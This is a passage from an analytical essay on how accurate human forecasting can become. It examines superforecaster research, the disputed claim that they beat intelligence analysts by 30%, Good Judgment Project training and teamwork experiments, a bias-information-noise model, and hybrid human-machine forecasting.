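| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Abstract pattern reasoning (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | 0.20 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they accounted for about a tenth of its variance across forecasters. Adding training, teams and the two measures of effort raised the correlation to 0.64 and the share of variance to about two fifths. Intelligence seemed to matter less with practice. The correlation between pattern reasoning and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

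These volunteers were already an unusual group. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, close to the MIT student average of 2.18. Kokotajlo relays Carl Shulman's point that a correlation within such a narrow range is almost certainly smaller than it would be in the whole population. So the low correlations don't mean that anyone could become a superforecaster by trying hard.

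The top row of the table does not prove that diligence makes people better forecasters, since people who are good at forecasting may enjoy it more and come back more often. In their book, Tetlock and Gardner go further and claim that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and found neither data nor a definition precise enough to measure. Good forecasters update their estimates more, but they also start with better ones. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the number of updates no longer predicted accuracy, as one would expect, but the other associations remained strong.

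This suggests that a fair amount of ordinary volunteers' room for improvement was due to a lack of effort. The same may be true of superforecasters. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question on questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days, or about one forecast a fortnight. I know of no evidence that accuracy stops improving beyond that rate.

### Turnover among the best

The evidence for Alexander's claim that the Samotsvety team beats ordinary superforecasters comes mainly from the team itself. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first place in 2020 and 2021 in the CSET-Foretell tournament, later called INFER. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259, where lower is better, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a team of "Pro Forecasters". Luck alone is unlikely to produce two wins in a row, with a bigger margin the second time.

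The size of the margin is harder to interpret. Two Brier scores on one question can't differ by more than 2, so a relative score of −3.259 must be a total over many questions, and a team can enlarge its total by answering more questions. Ratios of these totals don't mean much either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a team with a Samotsvety member whose relative score was four times better than that of the official top forecasters, but in the 2021 figures it was twelve times better.

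Samotsvety also gives Good Judgment Open scores for twelve of its members, ranging from 0.63 to 0.82 of the median score they competed against (lower is better). In Karvetski's data, the average superforecaster's score was 0.64 of the public average. On this rough measure, Samotsvety's members look like good superforecasters, which several of them officially are, but no better. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a few terrible scores raise an average more than a median, and because it leaves out whatever they gain by working together. Still, it is a reason to have Samotsvety and a team of superforecasters answer the same questions in an independent test before treating Samotsvety as the new record-holder.

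Individual rankings at the very top change quickly. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that of the humans in the top ten in spring 2026, only two, benshindel and MarcosO, were also in the top ten in the interim summer standings. Two AI systems were also in both top tens. Two human repeats is still more than chance would give in a large field. With 200 entrants and no skill, the expected number of repeats from a top ten would be 0.5. But the share who repeated is far below 70%, and Alexander says that every such contest involves a lot of luck.

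Leaders can be skilled even when turnover is high. Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of nearly equal skill, the summer contest was not over, and entrants come and go. The turnover does suggest that the leaders are close to one another in skill, but they are not necessarily close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

The persistence of superforecasters' lead confirms that they have real skill and that ordinary volunteers could do better. But it has the same limitation, because superforecasters could keep their lead either by reaching the ceiling every season or by falling short of it by the same amount every season. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody knew how close their research was to "the optimal forecasting frontier", and they could not have found out from two more seasons of superforecasters finishing at the top.

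When Karvetski combined superforecasters' forecasts on the same questions, using no other information, the score improved from 0.166 to 0.146. The average superforecaster could therefore have improved by at least 0.02 on those questions, so a single superforecaster is not at the limit of accuracy. This doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams and already allows the humans simple automated tools such as an average.

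## The comparison with intelligence analysts

The study behind the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30% didn't compare the two groups. Analysts have access to intercepted messages, satellite pictures and reports from spies, so they should be able to forecast more accurately than people who only follow the news. If superforecasters did beat them, either secrets are of little use in forecasting or analysts use them badly, and these two explanations have different implications for how accurate human forecasting can get.

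### Where the 30% comes from

The claim first appeared in David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed "participant in the project", Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst with access to secret data.

Later accounts changed who had beaten whom. Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*, says the GJP as a whole outperformed the analysts. The publisher, Penguin Random House, says the superforecasters beat the analysts' "collective judgment", which is usually much harder to beat than an average analyst. Karvetski also gave the superforecasters a lead of over 30%. Tetlock was more careful in *Edge Master Class 2015*. He said the project had beaten a prediction market inside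 the intelligence community by 25 or 30%, relying on Ignatius because the sources were classified.

The numbers usually cited in support come from an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. They compared the GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In this classified market, analysts traded shares in possible outcomes using points instead of money, and the price served as the group's probability. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) reports that thousands of people had joined the market and several hundred traded regularly.

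Goldstein and colleagues represented the GJP with the GJP method that was most accurate on these questions, a weighted poll called "All Surveys Logit". It combined the latest forecasts of selected participants, gave more weight to those with good records, expertise and promising psychological test results, and moved the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. The poll's average Brier score was 0.15 and the market's was 0.23, presumably on the GJP's 0 to 2 scale, so the poll's error was 34.7% lower (calculated from the unrounded scores).

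The poll drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc, have since confirmed that the company has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. They also note that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he may have seen results from an earlier year. In an endnote to the 2015 book, Tetlock offered to bet his reputation that superforecasters had beaten the analysts in every year in which the two groups could be compared. He may be right, but nobody has published the scores needed to check his claim.

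### How much of the gap is skill

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that part of the gap in the study came from how each side combined its forecasts. The GJP also ran a public prediction market, which did about as well as the classified one.

| Who forecast | Prediction market | Weighted poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
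| GJP volunteers | About the same as the analysts' market | 0.15 |
| Intelligence analysts | 0.23 | Nobody tried it |

The 34.7% gap is between the volunteers' poll and the analysts' market, so both the people and the method differ. When both groups used a market, the gap almost disappeared. A simple average of the GJP's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers were therefore behind the analysts, roughly level with them or well ahead, depending on the method used. Leech and Yagudin suspect that a weighted poll of analysts would have closed much of the gap, which is plausible but untested.

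The classified market probably combined its members' knowledge poorly. Few people can trade in such a market, and with few trades a price may not reflect what everyone knows. Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, found that five analysts working alone were about as accurate as the market on another set of questions. Since combining forecasts usually improves them, a market with hundreds of regular traders should have done better than that. (The comparison used prices from soon after the questions opened, when there may have been little trading.)

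The analysts in the market may also have had little reason to try hard. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, suggested in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that some may have treated it as a game or a break from work. An analyst who specialised in the Horn of Africa could have been guessing the price of the rouble. But the GJP's incentives weren't strong either. Tetlock says it paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy, so its members were competing for status.

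Two technical choices favoured the poll. Goldstein and colleagues picked this poll after seeing the results, although they say several other GJP methods came within 2% of it. They also averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions, which makes each day count for more when a question closes early. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day of a 100-day question and no chance afterwards. The first day's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 1% of it if the event doesn't. The best-scoring first-day forecast is therefore 99%, not 50%. The GJP rewarded its poll forecasters under this rule, whereas both markets used a rule without the flaw. Real questions are much less extreme than this example, and the effect on the gap may have been small.

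Some of the gap probably reflects individual skill. The weighted poll relied on skill too, since it gave more weight to people with good records. The following year, the GJP gave superforecasters their own market, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and the weighted poll's. If the weighted poll was a third better than the classified market one year, and the superforecasters' market was about as good as the weighted poll the next, then superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts if both groups had used markets. But this inference combines results from two different sets of questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the market and the poll were equally accurate. It also compares the top few per cent of the volunteers with whichever analysts chose to trade. A fairer comparison would use a team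 of the most accurate analysts, chosen by their scores in an earlier year.

The review concluded overall that top forecasters' advantage over experts is smaller than its reputation suggests. It found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, an unpublished extension of work on disease forecasting, the forecasters led by about 3%. In a later version of the review, IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, top forecasters still seem slightly better than experts.

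### Analysts' records and the difficulty of their questions

Canadian intelligence analysts have a very good forecasting record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the internal reports of a government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote the forecasts over about six years, with numerical probabilities that the unit removed from the finished reports. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0 to 1 scale. They explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's earlier research on political judgment.

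On the GJP's scale, 0.074 becomes 0.148, almost exactly the score of the weighted poll. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, also say that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadians. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the two groups answered different questions, which may not have been equally hard. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires near-certainty in the right answer. Mandel and Barnes had experts label forecasts easier or harder, but only after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers question what standard the experts used to call a forecast "harder".

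The outcomes of the Canadian events varied enough that someone who gave every forecast the same probability could have scored no better than 0.24. The events may still have been easy to predict for anyone who knew the region, because analysts chose which predictions to put in their reports. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes or vague wording. Counting the ambiguous ones raised the score to 0.090, and treating the vaguely worded ones as 50% forecasts raised it to 0.097, but both scores are still very good.

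These analysts were underconfident, so their 75% forecasts should have been closer to 90%. Mandel and Barnes found a formula that would have improved the average score from 0.074 to about 0.060, though they tested it on the same forecasts they had fitted it to. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), translated phrases such as "likely" into numbers and again found very good calibration but some underconfidence, so the caution was not limited to the first sample's numerical forecasts.

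American analysts looked much worse on harder questions. Stastny and Lehner took 99 predictions from 41 reports in which experts from several agencies had agreed on an assessment. They posted the predictions on the classified market and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42. The market's advantage was smallest on the questions posted after the longest delay, so late posting did not explain it.

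It is hard to know what probabilities the reports' writers had in mind. Among predictions that at least two readers interpreted, about a quarter received estimates that differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel argues that the readers largely substituted their own opinions. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, estimate that this bias accounts for roughly 12% of the variation. They add that policymakers also have to interpret the report, so its accuracy as readers understand it matters too.

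Mandel's reanalysis gives the following Brier scores. The last row is calculated from Stastny and Lehner's calibration results, which imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened.

| Forecast | Average Brier score (0 to 1 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |
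| Saying 0% every time | about 0.18 |

Someone who predicted that none of these events would happen would have done about as well as the market. The match is approximate, because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader. Stastny and Lehner thought the questions particularly challenging, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Only four of the 15 events that the market rated at around 70% happened. Both the market and the reports overstated the chance of change, and a forecaster could have corrected much of that error without secret information.

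Goldstein and colleagues compared the GJP's poll and the market on the same questions, so neither had an easier set. But the poll's 34.7% lead doesn't show how much more accurate it could have been, because that depends on how difficult the questions were. Its error could have fallen by 0.05 if the irreducible error was 0.10, but by only 0.01 if it was 0.14.

### What the secrets were worth

In the earlier example of the diplomat, secrets lower the irreducible error from 0.16 to 0.124. With those figures, if outsiders and insiders both score 0.18, the outsiders' headroom is 0.02 and the insiders' is 0.056. Whenever the two groups have equal scores, the insiders' headroom is larger by exactly the amount that secrets lower the irreducible error.

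If the secrets were worth nothing, both groups would have the same room to improve, but that room could be small or large. This would favour a low ceiling only to the extent that it ruled out secret information as a way to forecast better. If the secrets were valuable, the analysts wasted them, so people can forecast much worse than their information allows. The superforecasters might still have made perfect use of the news. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either result, provided their prediction is about humans and machines with the same information.

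Analysts can fail to benefit from secret information in several ways. The Washington Post column reports Tetlock's view that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make them less accurate. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. Analysts may also fail to pool what they know. In the first of his classes published by Edge (2015), Tetlock imagines presidential advisers who each have a different source, such as satellites, code-breaking, spies or phone data, and who all put the probability of an event at 75%. If they all started from 50% and their evidence is independent, each source favours the event by three to one. Four such sources favour it by 81 to one, or almost 99%, so a market that settled at 75% would leave out most of what its members knew.

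Stastny and Lehner have some evidence that readers learned useful information from the reports' analysis that the forecasts didn't convey. In 37 cases, readers moved their own probability away from the report's forecast after reading it, and 32 of those changes made them more accurate. But about 82% of the events never happened, so lowering a probability would usually have improved accuracy. If most of the 37 changes were downward, we would expect close to 32 improvements even if the readers had learned nothing.

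The readers' improvement from 0.194 to 0.150 would be better evidence, but the second figure may be wrong. Mandel gives its standard deviation as 0.355, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. It would require nearly every updated forecast to have been 0% or 100%. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that became more accurate and 91 that became less accurate, a difference that chance could explain.

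Secrets may also matter less in these contests than in intelligence work generally. A tournament needs questions that public events will settle, and Stastny and Lehner's market relied mainly on outlets such as the BBC and Reuters to settle its questions. Secrets should help most with questions such as whether a government has a hidden weapons programme, but outsiders could never score their forecasts on these.

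Past forecasts could show whether classified information helped the analysts. One could compare events to which the GJP's poll gave the same probability and see whether those that the classified market rated higher happened more often. Analysts might have added something by reading the news differently, so the GJP's public market should serve as a control. If adding the classified market's prices improved the poll's forecasts more than adding the public market's prices did, the analysts probably had useful classified information but used it badly. Otherwise, the information might have been worthless, or the analysts might have failed to reflect it in the market's prices.

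A randomised trial could distinguish between those last two possibilities. Researchers would give forecasters with security clearance the classified files for a random half of the questions, and combine everyone's forecasts by the same method. If even people with excellent forecasting records did no better with the files, the files probably added little useful information. Mandel has proposed giving the same questions to traditional analysts and to the market, which would compare the two methods but wouldn't show how much the classified files help.

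Even the easier test would need the agencies' help, because Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler know which 161 questions the GJP asked that year but not which 139 of them also appeared on the classified market. The US intelligence community also doesn't systematically check whether its estimates were accurate, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

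## Experiments on training and teamwork, and the kind of error they remove

Superforecasters differed from other volunteers in both talent and treatment, and we can't separate their effects using tournament records. The GJP had cleaner evidence about ordinary volunteers because it randomly chose who received training and who worked in a team. Randomly assigned groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large and repeated difference in their later accuracy must come from the training or teamwork. The data also give some idea of which errors people stop making as they improve. This matters for estimating the limits of human forecasting because random scatter in forecasts can always be removed in principle, but a lack of information may not be.

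### Random assignment to training and teams

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions of about 177 people each. Some received no training. Others received scenario training, in which they learned to imagine more possible futures and check that their probabilities added up. A third group received probability training, in which they learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. Within each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 who argued about the questions on a website.

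These were the average Brier scores in the middle two weeks of a question, on the 0 to 2 scale:

| First season | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

These are raw scores, so small differences don't mean much. On standardised scores, both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. People who saw others' forecasts did better than people who worked alone, and people in teams did better still. Few volunteers dropped out (7% in the first season and 3% in the second), so the differences are unlikely to come from weak forecasters quitting some groups more than others.

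The second season repeated the experiment with probability training only and just over 200 people in each combination of training and teamwork. Both effects appeared again. The test was slightly biased against finding a benefit from training, because some of the "untrained" forecasters had received scenario training the year before.

Besides putting forecasters in teams, the project taught them how to explain their forecasts, criticise one another constructively and insist on good evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of these lessons from the effect of working together. Team members who commented more were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2, but this may be because keen forecasters both comment more and forecast better.

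Training improved calibration in both seasons, but the improvement was barely statistically significant. The effects of training and teamwork on resolution were much clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor's allowance for poor calibration therefore wouldn't account for most of these volunteers' improvement.

In the first season, the gains from training and teamwork nearly added up. Probability training alone lowered the score by 0.04 and teamwork alone lowered it by 0.07, so both together should have brought it from 0.40 down to 0.29, and the actual figure was 0.30. But in the second season, untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, and adding a second kind of help improved scores less than the first had.

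### What an hour of training taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on all four seasons of the training experiment. The module never took more than an hour. From the third season it was called CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters covered reasoning about probability: comparison classes, hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts when news arrives, mathematical models, post-mortems on past forecasts, and selecting which questions to work on. KNOW added political advice about powerful people, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and wildcards.

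A comparison class is a group of similar cases that gives a forecaster a starting probability. Chang and colleagues illustrate it with the American claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only about 13% of all countries, and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries, had such weapons. An analyst who started from those figures would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had them.

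| Season | Brier score without training (0 to 2) | With training | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenario) |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, although their scores for the second season show 12%. The smaller gains came after the project added the political advice and better graphics, but the questions and many of the people had also changed by then, so this isn't evidence that the new material did harm.

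A gain of 0.02 to 0.05 is modest compared with the superforecasters' lead of about 0.20 over untrained people working alone, but it is remarkable for an hour's training, particularly as the benefit lasted for a season of eight to ten months. The online tutorial contained no news about Syria or the euro, only advice on how to think about such news. If that advice removed a tenth of someone's error, that person had not been making the best possible use of the news.

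It is less clear which part of the advice worked. In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes had an average standardised Brier score of 0.17, against 0.37 for those with no box ticked. The political principles showed no such benefit. But forecasters chose the principles themselves rather than being assigned them at random, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

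The effect of practice is also hard to judge, because people chose how much to practice. A season of experience did not improve accuracy by itself. In the second season, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39, and in the third the veterans did slightly worse. People who made more forecasts per question were again more accurate. Training seems to have encouraged people to forecast more often, at least in some years. In the third season, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.90. Chang and colleagues estimate that the extra forecasts explained part of the training effect in the first and third seasons, but found no clear sign of this in the other two.

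In the first season, people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability gained less from scenario training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the most skilled trainees had reached an accuracy ceiling, but the pattern did not return in any later season, so it may have been chance. They also proposed studying more advanced training for superforecasters. A better test of the ceiling would give such training to half of a group of superforecasters and see whether they became more accurate than the rest.

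### Averaging, weighting and extremising

The GJP then combined its volunteers' forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning method as pooling many people's opinions, weighting them by past performance and extremising the result (pushing it away from 50%).

Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel out. If one person's forecast happens to be too high and another's too low, their average will be closer to the truth than at least one of them. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) estimated the benefit of a simple average for untrained GJP volunteers working alone, thirty days before a question resolved. Averaging improved their expected score by 0.07 on the 0 to 1 scale by removing noise. It also made the forecasts too cautious, which worsened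 the score by 0.02, so the net gain was 0.05.

Satopää and colleagues tested a weighting that favours forecasters for both past accuracy and frequent updating. A separate step drops the oldest forecasts. Both steps help the average reflect what the best-informed people know.

Forecasts are extremised for the reason shown by Tetlock's example of the four advisers, who each said 75% but together had evidence for almost 99%. A made-up game shows how a formula can recover some of that lost confidence. Someone tosses three fair coins, and the event happens if at least two land heads. Three people each see a different coin. Anyone who sees heads should say 75%, because the event then fails only if both other coins are tails. Anyone who sees tails should say 25%, and people who forecast this way are each perfectly calibrated.

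| Coins | Three forecasts | Average | After extremising | Does the event happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three heads | 75%, 75%, 75% | 75% | 90% | Yes |
| Two heads | 75%, 75%, 25% | 58% | 66% | Yes |
| One head | 75%, 25%, 25% | 42% | 34% | No |
| No heads | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 10% | No |

Together, the three people know the outcome for certain, but their average never goes above 75% or below 25%. The extremised column converts the average into odds and squares them, so 75%, or three to one, becomes nine to one, or 90%. On the 0 to 1 scale, each person's expected score is 0.188, compared with 0.146 for the average and 0.088 for the extremised average. Extremising more strongly would bring the score closer to zero.

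If all three people had watched the same coin, the event would happen 75% of the time when they all said 75%, and using the same formula to extremise their forecast to 90% would worsen their score from 0.188 to 0.21. How far to extremise therefore depends on how much of the group's information overlaps, and the GJP had to learn this from past questions.

Averaged forecasts can also be too timid even when everybody has the same information, because probabilities can't go above 100%. When the right answer is 97%, a careless forecaster can be at most three points too high but could be forty points too low, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. Satopää and colleagues avoided most of this effect by converting each probability to a scale without end points, averaging there and converting the average back to a probability.

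Training and averaging remove some of the same errors. Trained forecasters have less random error left for averaging to cancel, and Satopää and colleagues found that averaging removed less noise when the crowd consisted of teammates. So one shouldn't expect a crowd of trained teams to improve by the sum of the separate gains from training, teamwork and averaging.

### The bias, information and noise model

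*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examines how much of each gain came from less noise. It explains the three terms with another coin game, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%.

- Information moves forecasts in step with what happens. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.
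- Bias moves forecasts in one direction. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%.
- Noise moves forecasts for reasons unconnected with the outcome. A forecaster who sees some unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, will also say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.

On the 0 to 1 scale, the ignorant forecaster expects to score 0.1875 in this game. Real information improves the score to 0.125. The noisy forecaster makes the same two forecasts equally often but scores 0.25, worse than the ignorant forecaster.

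Real questions have no coins to inspect, so the model uses a hypothetical total of all the signals, past and future, that bear on an event. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has a private impression of this total. Bias is the average difference between the impression and the total. Information is how closely the two vary together (their covariance), and noise is the rest of the variation in the impression. Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means omniscience.

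Satopää and colleagues applied this model to yes-or-no questions from the GJP's four seasons, using between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison. They rewrote the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and used each person's forecast as it stood thirty days before the question resolved. They then estimated the levels of bias, information and noise that best explained both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a group's forecasts vary a lot from question to question but the variation doesn't match the outcomes, it counts as noise in the model.

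To divide a gain among bias, information and noise, they started with the less accurate group's estimates of all three and replaced them one at a time with the more accurate group's. Each one's contribution depends on the order of replacement, so they averaged the results over all six orders. The table's last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Comparison | Reduction in expected Brier score | Part due to less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
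| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, for people working alone | 7.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 12.2% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 14.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 17.9% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained ordinary teams | 33.3% | 16.9% | 51% |

Training made people more consistent but hardly changed bias as measured in the model, even though it was meant to correct biases such as overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches into numbers, for instance by teaching them that 95% means odds of 19 to one while 90% means only nine to one. Teamwork reduced both noise and bias and increased information, as one would hope when people share news and challenge each other. Satopää and colleagues describe noise reduction as the main driver in every case, which is fair for training but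 slightly overstated for teamwork, where it accounts for about half of the improvement.

These results fit the improvement in resolution that Mellers and colleagues found. Noise scrambles a forecaster's ranking of events, so removing it helps the forecaster separate likely events from unlikely ones, even without learning anything new.

The split depends on some strong assumptions, including that everyone in a group has the same bias, information and noise, and that forecasters are unaware of their own noise, since otherwise they would correct for it. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, even when someone overstates every probability in the same predictable way, so part of what it calls noise is the miscalibration that Narayanan and Kapoor want to set aside. "Noise" could also include anything systematic that the model fails to describe. Satopää and colleagues tested this with simulated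 data and with a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game. When the experimenters gave people more information, or scrambled some of the moves at random, the model detected the right change.

### The noise left in superforecasters

Noise in a forecast is unrelated to the outcome, so a forecaster could in principle remove it without learning any new fact about the world. If superforecasters' forecasts still contain noise, then individually they have not reached the limit of human forecasting. We can conclude this without knowing the true probability of an event such as a coup.

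They do seem to have some left. The model's estimate of noise is 1.02 for untrained people working alone, 0.65 for trained ordinary teams and 0.28 for superforecasters, with a plausible range for the superforecasters of 0.15 to 0.47. (The model doesn't allow noise below zero, so the range could never include it, but 0.15 is not especially close.)

Those units mean little by themselves, but Satopää and colleagues also give a formula for the Brier score expected from any mix of bias, information and noise. We can use it to calculate what each group would score if it kept its information but had no bias or noise. The figures below come from putting the researchers' average estimates into that formula.

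| Expected Brier score (0 to 1 scale) | As estimated | Without bias and noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Untrained people could almost halve their error without learning anything more about the events, which would make them about as accurate as superforecasters are now. Superforecasters could still reduce their own error by about a fifth, nearly all of it through less noise. I trust these proportions more than the scores, because the model overstates everyone's error. The real averages on these questions were 0.19 and 0.08. But the reduction of a fifth is fairly close to the 12% in Karvetski's comparison, which came from averaging superforecasters' forecasts.

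In about the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters also underestimated the chance of change and became more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling to finish first. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% usually improves a forecaster's score slightly, but it worsens their expected score.

Superforecasters' probabilities are still precise. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions to see whether the detail carried any information. If a superforecaster's choice between 62% and 68% were arbitrary, rounding both to the same value should not reduce accuracy, and might even improve it by removing noise.

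| Added error after rounding | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To seven official phrases, such as "very likely" | 0.5% (0.6%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| To seven equal ranges | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| To three ranges | 5.9% (3.6%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| To two ranges | 15.0% (9.9%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The first figure in each cell is the average increase in Brier score across questions, and the figure in brackets is the median. The averages are enormous partly because superforecasters' scores are so good. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001 on the 0 to 1 scale. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises this to about 0.005, roughly fifty times as much, though the absolute increase is trivial. The official phrases have narrow categories at both ends of the scale, so rounding to them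 raises scores much less than rounding to seven equal ranges.

Rounding also made superforecasters less accurate in the middle of the scale, where changing forecasts of between 43% and 56% to 50% added 1.8% to their average error. The events in forecasting tournaments are therefore predictable enough for superforecasters to make fairly fine distinctions between probabilities, so forecasts about world politics can be more precise than the "likely" and "unlikely" that a sceptic would allow. The study doesn't establish the limit of that precision, since finer or different distinctions might be possible.

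### When only better information helps

Averaging superforecasters' forecasts well removes most of the individual noise, and Narayanan and Kapoor already allow the human side to use an average. The error that matters for their prediction is therefore the error left after averaging. It corresponds to most of the remaining 0.10 in the table of model scores, and only more information could reduce it.

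We can't tell from the model how much of that information existed when the forecast was made. Its imaginary total includes signals that arrive only afterward, so even a forecaster who knew everything knowable thirty days ahead would have an information level below 1. Superforecasters' estimated 0.60 could be close to the best anyone could do at that distance, or well below it. Satopää and colleagues treat 0.60 as a rough guide to what people can achieve in such tournaments. That is reasonable as a description of the record, but it doesn't establish a limit.

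Their 2022 paper compared plain averaging with methods designed to merge information scattered among forecasters. If each forecaster knows something different, such methods should beat a plain average, as extremising does in the game with three coins. For untrained people working alone, they did much better than averaging. For superforecasters, nothing that Satopää and colleagues tried clearly improved on averaging, except when the question was about to resolve. They infer that superforecasters' disagreements are mostly noise, that there may be little useful public information left to add, and that superforecasters "might even be approaching the limits of epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

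The inference about disagreements is convincing, but the one about public information needs more support, because superforecasters shared news in their teams. In the coin game, if three people have all watched the same coin, their estimates will differ only by noise, and no formula will improve on their average, even though none of them has looked at the other two coins. Finding out whether superforecasters were all overlooking the same thing requires information from outside the group.

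In IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017, research teams competed to combine ordinary forecasters with statistical models. Beger (2019), whose team built one of the automated forecasters, reports that the first trial, in 2018, had more than 150 questions about politics, economics, health and other subjects. Hundreds of volunteers and paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered them, along with automated models.

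One of the two finalists was a system called SAGE. It asked people to forecast from information supplied by machine-learning methods (USC Viterbi, *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, 2020). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) reports that users could treat a model's forecast as an objective starting point for their own. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to more skilled forecasters, and corrected for overconfidence. In the paper's test, 1,085 users forecast 398 problems over eight months.

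IARPA reports that the programme increased accuracy by 10% over a human-only baseline. An hour of training achieved about as much, but the programme's gain may have come from a different source. A model that extrapolates an oil price or a count of disease cases can reduce noise by giving everyone the same sensible starting point, and add information by using years of data that a volunteer would never look up. The 10% figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing noise and how much from adding information.

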